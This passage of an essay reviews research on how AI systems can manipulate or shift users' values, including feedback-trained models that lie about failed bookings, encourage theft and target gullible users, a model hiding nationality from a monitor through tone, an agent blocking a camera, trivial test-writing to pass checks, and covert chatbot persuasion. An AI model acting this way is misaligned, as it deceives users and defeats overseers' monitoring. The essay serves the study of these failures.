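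lag = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Suppose *v* is 1 and *w* is 0.5. Without an assistant, α is 0 and the lag is 2. With an assistant that has some influence (α = 0.2) but updates slowly (λ = 0.1), the lag is 6. If the assistant updates quickly (λ = 0.8), the lag is only 2.5. The slow assistant holds the user back just because it is still fitted to who they used to be.

This is a gentler form of lock-in than Bob's, since nothing in the model is trying to keep the user as they were, but it may be harder to notice. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as M is close to V, so a user and an assistant who agree with each other can both fall far behind E without the user losing trust. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and recommend assistants that adapt as their users and surroundings change.

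Their results depend on using a single number, α, for both how closely the assistant follows its picture of the user and how strongly it influences them. A better-aligned assistant therefore automatically has more power to hold its user back. Real assistants might follow their picture of the user closely without having so much influence. The model also includes E, an outside standard by which some values work better than others, although Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims about which values people should hold. Carroll and colleagues have no such standard for Bob, so they must choose among his own conflicting ratings.

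Setting α to zero gives the simulation an exact no-intervention baseline, with the same users and events but no influence from assistants. Nobody can rerun a real person's life that way. The nearest substitute is to randomly assign some people to go without the system and compare them with those who use it. This can show how the system changes people on average, but not what a particular user would have been like without it.

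## Training AI on approval given before or after the outcome

Developers who train an AI system on people's approval have to decide when to ask for it. A user can rate advice as soon as she has read it, or after she has followed it and seen what happened. Chatbots mostly collect ratings right away, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and retrained it in rounds. In each round, it talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the Llama model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth,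 and used the new version in the next round.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool always failed with an error that only the model could see, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage addiction, theft and violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

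Other users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the setup so that users who tried it enjoyed it and therefore rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows how training can produce a self-ratifying recommendation that nobody intended.

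### Two users in a hundred

Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice.

The model could recognise susceptible users because it had notes on each user's character, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both types, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with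 susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

An average satisfaction score would hide this. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to reveal it. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, in amounts up to three quarters of the total. In the therapy conversations this barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Second, they had another language model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips,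 for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The vetoing model often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

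All of these users were simulated, and apart from those who tried the risky activity, nothing happened to them that might have changed their ratings. Williams and colleagues use the term *feedback gaming* for the model's exploitation of flaws in how people rate answers, which they distinguish from deeper, lasting changes to what people value. For example, a user whose flight was never booked still wants to fly, but she would rate the assistant very differently after discovering at the airport that she had no booking.

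### Asking after the outcome

This suggests an obvious remedy, which is to ask her at the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a cheaper version called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It shows evaluators a simulated outcome, so that nobody has to miss a real flight. Their main experiment was about shopping, and the training worked like this:

1. A simulated customer asks an assistant about three products. The assistant can see all their features, but the customer can't.
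2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. A *world model*, a language model that predicts consequences, reports what happens next, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer compares this experience with another one and chooses the better.
5. The developers train the assistant on many such choices.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other assistants on choices that customers made before step 3. They also measured how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

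When trained on immediate feedback, one version of the assistant earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average benefit was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but benefit rose to 0.18.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't affect the world model's report if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. Mistakes in the report therefore give the assistant no reason to lie. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant's own model to predict the outcomes, customers' average benefit was still 0.12.

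They then recruited 200 people online to shop with the finished assistants, which partly makes up for the lack of real users in the earlier experiments. The participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
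| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told the two assistants apart.

### Asking before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend the opposite. They worry about systems that take many steps, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, since it credits each step with the rewards that follow:

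score of a step = reward now + all later rewards

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

score of a step = reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The agent takes a step, and an overseer scores how promising it looks without seeing its outcome. Training then adjusts the agent to raise the score of that step alone. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

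In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and a larger one for a program that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but didn't use the program's reward to train the test-writing step. That model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

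In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion, and its later decision followed the tone. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

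The third was a grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while being monitored by a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as the designers intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome to score the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back, because the model being trained learned to rewrite applications in ways that steered the copy. They cite this as evidence against hindsight feedback, and prefer to keep giving approval in advance and address flattery by helping overseers judge each step better.

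The evidence doesn't settle whether approval works better before or after the outcome, because neither paper runs both methods on the same task. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded the use of nationality, so approval based on outcomes was bound to encourage it. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether a television had a certain feature, which the assistant could not fake. Hindsight works well when the outcome is a good measure of success but the person's expectations are not. MONA is more useful when a system could tamper with the measure before anyone reads it.

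MONA can also discourage good actions whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have rated it poorly. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that current systems didn't yet need MONA and proposed it for much more capable ones.

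### When the evaluator's values change

In these experiments, good advice doesn't change what anyone wants. A shopper who needs an 8K television still needs one after the purchase. Liang and colleagues build this into their theory by giving each person one fixed reward function. They prove that stopping the simulation after N steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N + 1) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

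where γ, which is less than 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. So waiting longer always brings the verdict closer to the truth, provided the person's values stay put. If following the advice changes those values, waiting longer may instead bring the verdict closer to that of a person the advice has created.

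The method runs into difficulty with Alice, whose assistant soothes her into giving up on healthy eating. The world model might predict that a year later she eats burgers most days, has worse blood tests and feels content. An evaluator with Alice's original values would rate the assistant poorly, while one who imagined being Alice a year later would rate it well. Liang and colleagues don't have to choose between these evaluators because the two agree in their shopping example.

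Considering a hypothetical heroin addiction, Yudkowsky wanted his present values to judge an accurate forecast. Simulated hindsight is a practical version of this if developers choose the evaluator with the original values, but it then has the weaknesses of any earlier judgment. The evaluator in step 4 is also the customer who has just talked to the assistant, so that conversation may have changed their values before the evaluation.

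MONA does better against slow persuasion. Suppose Alice is the overseer and the assistant can begin by encouraging or reassuring her. She scores encouragement at 4 and would later score weeks of salad at 5. She scores reassurance at 2, because she can see where it leads, but once reassured she would score weeks of burgers at 9. (These figures are invented.) Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores, getting 9 for encouragement and 11 for reassurance, so it trains the assistant to reassure her. MONA uses only the first scores, 4 and 2, so it trains the assistant to encourage her.

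But if the reassurance works while she is still reading it, she might score it at 6, and MONA would then train the assistant to soothe her too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the approval of the current step. They say it can't fix sycophancy within a single reply. They also let the agent explain a step before the overseer judges it, but warn that this makes the problem more likely. An explanation lasting several weeks, like the one that taught Marta to love her marsh, would be a very long step, so developers would have to divide it up and get approval for each part.

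Even then, Alice could gradually change without the assistant intending it, because each step she approved would influence how she judged the next. A separate overseer who doesn't talk to the assistant would have more stable judgment, but Alice would then be living by someone else's prediction of what is good for her.

### Goals that the system can only discover

Developers can try to make sure that a system gains nothing by changing the people who give approval, instead of changing when they give it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goals while acting. It compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor",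 the child can choose their own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. A stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

P(goal, given what the agent has seen) = Σ P(goal, given the world) × P(world, given what the agent has seen)

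The sum covers every possible world. The agent's observations can change its estimate of which world it is in, but not which goal goes with each world. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed.

A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program should try to make White or Black win, and the program will play that side. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals but keep the sides the same, so that it will be trying to make its opponent win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program does best by swapping them because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

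The researchers tested the career example on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned never to ask. An agent that hadn't asked counted as half a banker, so it went straight for the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but the reward was −0.1 by the standard the researchers treated as correct.

The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent that has to pursue whatever goal someone writes on paper in the next hour can write an easy goal itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it must instead pursue the goal the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. On the grid, the corrected agent had to serve whatever goal the mother would have given, and in the same situation it went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

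For Alice, this would mean an assistant that serves the values she would have had without it. That protects her from being soothed, but it has the same flaw as the no-intervention baseline for Derek, the would-be poet. It also makes changing her mind difficult. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, so the developers have to settle a great deal in advance. In the experiments, they could do this by declaring that the mother was right. But if what a childless woman comes to want depends on what happens to her, there may be no such fact about whether she should want a child.

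### Ignoring what the system gains through the person

An earlier paper by the lead author of *MONA* starts from the observation that some things are both hard to score and easy to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these *delicate*, and a person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Instead of trying to say which beliefs are good, they stop the system from earning anything by changing them. A *path-specific objective* scores an action as if the delicate thing had turned out as it would have under some default action:

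score of action = expected reward, with the person's values set to what they would have been under the default

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a man is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short way. The corrected agent calculates as though he will stay where he is, so it counts no gain from pushing him and goes the long way. But if he falls in by accident, it will take the short way.

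That is usually sensible, but less reassuring in Bob's case. A recommender that treated his beliefs as delicate would have no incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he became one by accident, a version that takes his current values as the default would keep him that way.

Developers can set the default by simulating a harmless system, using a rule for how values normally develop, or freezing people's current values. Freezing is the easiest, but it can lock people into those values. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy habits of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits even if he was about to start questioning them. Simulating a harmless system avoids this problem only if the simulation is accurate, and Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects over more than one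 step, experiments alone can't supply the numbers the simulation needs.

An AI can also change people without having any reason to. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the person's values are *stable*, meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change them. The paper suggests that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but that seems doubtful for someone who spends hours a day with one assistant.

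MONA continued this line of work in 2025. Its proof uses the same kind of causal diagram, but it removes the connections that run through later steps and keeps the one that runs through the overseer's current opinion. In principle, developers could combine the two approaches and score each step as if the overseer's values had not changed. They would then have to estimate what the overseer would have thought without the persuasion, which they can't observe.

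### Charging for the change

Designers can also penalize a system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues first train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then train the recommender to score well on three sets of preferences at once: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. Random recommendations are a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

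They tested this on simulated users whose preferences could change. The table shows the total scores for a recommender that plans ahead.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

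The second recommender was trained to maximise the total across the three standards, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is hardly surprising. It is more informative that the protection reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company paid by the click might not accept. When the researchers repeated the training using only their learned model of the users, as a real company would have to, the total fell only slightly, to 15.52.

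The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed they knew how users' preferences determine their clicks. On a real platform, they would have to guess this. In the simulation, the method worked nearly as well when their guess was somewhat wrong, but real people's preferences may also change in more complicated ways than the simulated users' did.

A large enough gain can also outweigh the penalty, a weakness this method shares with Pettigrew's weighted sum. Suppose each of the three standards has equal weight and Bob would stay unexposed under random recommendations. Leaving him alone earns 10 by each standard, or 30 per step. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracies earns 100 by his new preferences and −100 by each of the other two standards, or −100 per step, so the recommender leaves him alone. But if showing him conspiracies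 earned more than 230 by his new preferences, the total would exceed 30 per step, and converting him would earn more over a long enough horizon.

A higher penalty would protect Bob more securely but, like the cap in Kanwal and Tran's 2026 model, it would also stop Diana's trainer.

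## What conversations with chatbots do to people's values

Most of these experiments used simulated users, and the researchers set how easily those users' preferences changed. Real people may be harder to influence. Their moral judgments also change without a chatbot's influence, so any study of chatbots has to separate those changes from the ones the chatbot causes.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices change without AI persuasion. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as their number of children, the years of life they would gain and how much they drank before falling ill. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over about two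 weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Some of this inconsistency probably came from inattention, but about half of the participants gradually came to rely more on the factors that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI trained on people's choices should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but that the choices alone don't show which has happened. They asked people who finished all five sessions to describe how they decided, but not why their answers had changed.

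In a randomised experiment, this kind of instability does little harm because it affects the treated and untreated groups alike. It becomes a serious problem when researchers use a person's first answer to decide which way to push them.

### Arguing against the first answer

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each participant read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

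In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated everything again.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
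|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, in line with what the chatbot argued for. But it always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is a 6, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7. If she answers 7, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later her answer will on average be 6, a point lower, even if she has forgotten the whole conversation.

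The control ratings in the table can't rule this out. They include both high and low first ratings, so if both drift towards the middle, the average hardly changes. The study's overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. When a rating falls from 8 to 7, it adds 0.125 to the score in the persuasion rounds, because the chatbot was trying to lower it, but subtracts 0.125 in the control rounds.

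Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in a supplement by separating the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot argued against did. So the immediate effect is probably real, although some of it may come from spending five minutes thinking about the manager instead of about cats.

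Teng and colleagues' check on the two-week effect is much weaker. By then the high control ratings had fallen significantly too. The check compares only the second and third ratings. Over those two weeks, the high control ratings fell while the persuaded ratings stayed where the chatbot had left them. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern would appear if its effect had vanished.

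Suppose the persuaded and control ratings both start at 7.5. The chatbot immediately lowers the persuaded ratings to 6.9, and the control ratings drift down to 6.9 by themselves over the next two weeks. As in the study, the persuaded ratings have held steady and the control ratings have fallen, yet here the two end up identical. A proper check would compare the change from first rating to third in persuaded and control ratings that started equally high. Teng and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant in either direction.

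Even the immediate effect is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It was limited to judgments of particular cases, and people's views on how severely to punish the same behaviour changed little and inconsistently. Someone can be persuaded that the manager had reasons for what he did without caring any less about fairness.

### A shift that faded within the hour

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly, using a standard questionnaire in which people say how closely they resemble short portraits of people with different priorities. Two hundred American adults read three real dilemmas, including one from someone who had been offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner liked their current city. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered a third of the questionnaire.

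Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told these models to help people think without recommending anything, and had not mentioned any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 6, and it occurred with all three models. It came mainly from people caring more about personal advancement, and they did not report caring much less about others. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may partly explain the shift.

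Everyone tackled the third dilemma without AI, and by then the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the readers and the others. About a third of the gap closed because the readers had also drifted towards personal goals, and the rest closed because the others moved back. The session typically lasted 29 minutes.

This is consistent with the results of Teng and colleagues. Their chatbot was trying to persuade people, and they asked about the same cases again. Someone who has concluded that the manager isn't so bad may remember that conclusion two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma each time, so a lasting effect would have required a more general change.

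A temporary shift can have permanent results if the person makes a decision while it lasts. During a shift that lasts half an hour, someone could accept a job in another city. They may then spend years among colleagues who care a great deal about promotion and come to care about it too. The conversation would have changed their values indirectly, and researchers could not have predicted the change from a questionnaire at the end of the session.

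The shift wouldn't have shown up in satisfaction ratings either. Participants rated all three models favourably, and those who gave higher ratings were not detectably more likely to have shifted.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot for their own purposes. After four weeks, they were randomly assigned to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation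 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues also argued against people's first answers, but their design deals with the drift that spoils Teng's two-week result. They scored the comparison groups, too, by how far each person moved away from their original view, so any drift towards the middle affected every group equally and cancelled out.

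The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. Even those it reached changed their views much less than people did after the open conversation, perhaps because a sentence or two in passing is a weak argument. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings to mention basic income heard more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

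This is reassuring about elections, but less so about personal advice. Alice asks her diet assistant about food every day, so it has regular opportunities to persuade her. Her conversations would be closer to the single open argument, repeated for months, which none of these experiments tested.

The covert group did notice something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to go on using it. After the open conversation, people were far more likely to think the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, but they still changed their answers. So recognising persuasion does not protect people much against it. Teng and colleagues infer that their participants missed the attempt to persuade them, because the participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But the researchers never asked them whether either chatbot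 had been trying to change their minds, so it is unclear whether participants missed the attempt.

There is only partial evidence on how long the effect of an open conversation lasts. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey people again four weeks later, but they cancelled the second survey because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was randomly assigned either to present it favourably or to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version made people's views more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

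That is better evidence of a lasting effect than Teng's. But an opinion about social media or basic income is not a core value. Someone might stop supporting basic income simply on learning what it costs. The three experiments show that a chatbot can change a specific opinion quickly and that some of the change can last for weeks, but none shows a lasting change in what people care about more generally.

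### What people ask Claude to judge

Experiments show what chatbots can do to people who agree to talk to them for a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, their term for when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values.

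Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the researchers, illustrates distorted value judgments with a person deciding whether to quit a job. After talking to Claude, the person starts to give more weight to titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment they really care about. Rahman's participants moved in roughly this direction, but only briefly.

Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning how far the user handed moral judgments over to Claude. They rated it mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on moral questions, moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user did so systematically, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance". To protect users' privacy, a version of Claude graded the conversations. In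 a separate test, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, though that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

| Potential for distorted value judgments | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Mild | About 1 conversation in 70 |
| Moderate | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | About 1 in 2,100 |

At the rate found for severe cases, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 of them daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

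Claude usually gave its views in answer to a question, such as whether the user was in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Its verdicts were confident, and users seldom argued. People ask friends and priests the same questions, and an outside opinion may be useful. The figures therefore measure how often people let Claude judge for them, not how often their values changed.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user later regretting listening to Claude. They found none for value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, though they warn that this doesn't mean such distortion never happened. People may not realise their values have changed, and those who do may not go back and tell the chatbot.

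### Thumbs up, and then regret

To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, values or actions.

When the transcript suggested that users had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values, the share of thumbs up fell below average. Many of the actions users regretted involved messages to partners or relatives that Claude had drafted, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave their conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

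The method almost guarantees the lower ratings, so they are weak evidence that people eventually see through bad influence on their values. The researchers identified distorted values and actions largely by signs of regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is likely to rate it badly. A user who was pleased that their values had changed would have shown no regret. If Alice thanked her assistant for helping her relax about food, the researchers would have had little way to distinguish her from other satisfied users.

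The false beliefs are more informative because the researchers could identify them without using regret as the test. Some users became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them. Most kept believing and still liked the conversations that had persuaded them. These users are the closest real counterparts to Bob after his conversion, although a transcript can't show how much they already believed before the conversations.

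The definition is also limited because we need to know which values are someone's own before we can say that a judgment isn't true to them. Sharma and colleagues mean deep principles that stay fairly constant across situations, and they think people must discover these for themselves. That works for a user who sends a cruel message and is ashamed of it an hour later, but it doesn't tell us which values are a woman's own if she sincerely valued her independence before she had a child and sincerely values family life afterwards.

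The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer. Still, if developers trained Claude directly on these ratings, they would probably reward it for making people's judgments for them, much as training on simulated approval rewarded harmful advice.

The researchers tested whether a standard preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model was therefore less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest, but it did little to filter out disempowering answers.

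### Testing for self-ratification

None of these researchers asked people whether they endorsed how they had changed. Teng and colleagues asked how likeable and convincing the chatbot was. Velez and colleagues asked whether the chatbot seemed biased and whether people had learned something from it. Rahman and colleagues revealed the purpose of their study at the end and let people withdraw their data, but did not ask whether they welcomed the shift. In any of these experiments, the researchers could easily have shown participants their answers from before and after the conversation and asked which they stood by.

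Their answers would still be hard to interpret, since approval is evidence of good advice only if people are less likely to give it after bad advice. A direct test of self-ratification would therefore give similar people opposite recommendations. For example, researchers could recruit 1,200 people who have one free evening a week and can't decide whether to take a course that would help their career or volunteer for a local charity. The experiment could run like this:

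1. Everyone rates both options and completes a values questionnaire twice, a week apart, to show how much their answers vary without any advice. They also say whether they would welcome coming to care more about their career, or more about helping others.
2. Whatever their answers, the researchers randomly assign 400 people to a chatbot that recommends the course, 400 to one that recommends volunteering, and 400 to a plain description of both.
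3. Everyone chooses freely and spends three months on their choice.
4. They repeat the ratings and the questionnaire, and those who received a recommendation say whether it was good. Then they see their original answers and say which set they stand by.
5. People who never spoke to either chatbot read anonymous accounts of the three months, without knowing what anyone was advised to do, and judge how well each choice turned out.

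Researchers should tell participants from the start that a chatbot may argue for one side, chosen at random. The groups are large because lasting effects may be small. If each chatbot moved people 0.10 standard deviations toward its side, the same size as the social media effect after three weeks, the two groups would differ by 0.20 standard deviations. With 400 people in each group, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

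Suppose the results came out as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| Recommendation | Preferred the course before | Preferred the course after | Approved of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the course | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Volunteer | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| None | 50% | 50% | Not asked |

People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should differ only in what the chatbot told them. If 80 per cent of each group approve of the recommendation they received, then at least 60 per cent of people would have approved of whichever recommendation they received, since 80 + 80 − 100 = 60. Those people's approval doesn't show which recommendation was better. Howard's all-futures test requires this comparison between futures. Nobody can live through both, but comparing two randomly chosen groups can approximate it.

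High approval in both groups might be harmless, since people can enjoy either way of spending an evening. The evidence for self-ratification would be much stronger if each group had also come to value what its chatbot recommended, and if outside judges thought one choice had turned out clearly worse. The people who made that choice would then be judging poor advice good by values the advice had given them. If many of them had said beforehand that they would not welcome such a change, their earlier and later judgments would conflict in the way that makes Alice's case hard.

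People also grow attached to whatever they have been doing, whether or not a machine suggested it. To measure this, researchers could add a group that gets no advice and is assigned one of the two options by lottery. If these people approved of their option as strongly as those the chatbot advised, and their values changed as much, the cause would be the three months spent with the option, not the chatbot.

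Choosing the outside judges is harder. Ambitious judges would favour the course and charitable judges would favour the volunteering, so the researchers should pick people whose questionnaire answers match those the participants gave at the start. These judges would know how things turned out without having been through the change. But they would still apply the participants' earlier values, so they might miss something the participants had learned to appreciate.

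Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot that talks them into having children, and joining a weekly class is a much smaller decision. Larger decisions might therefore produce self-ratification even if the experiment found none, but finding it even in such a small decision would be worrying.

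## An assistant asked to help its user acquire new values

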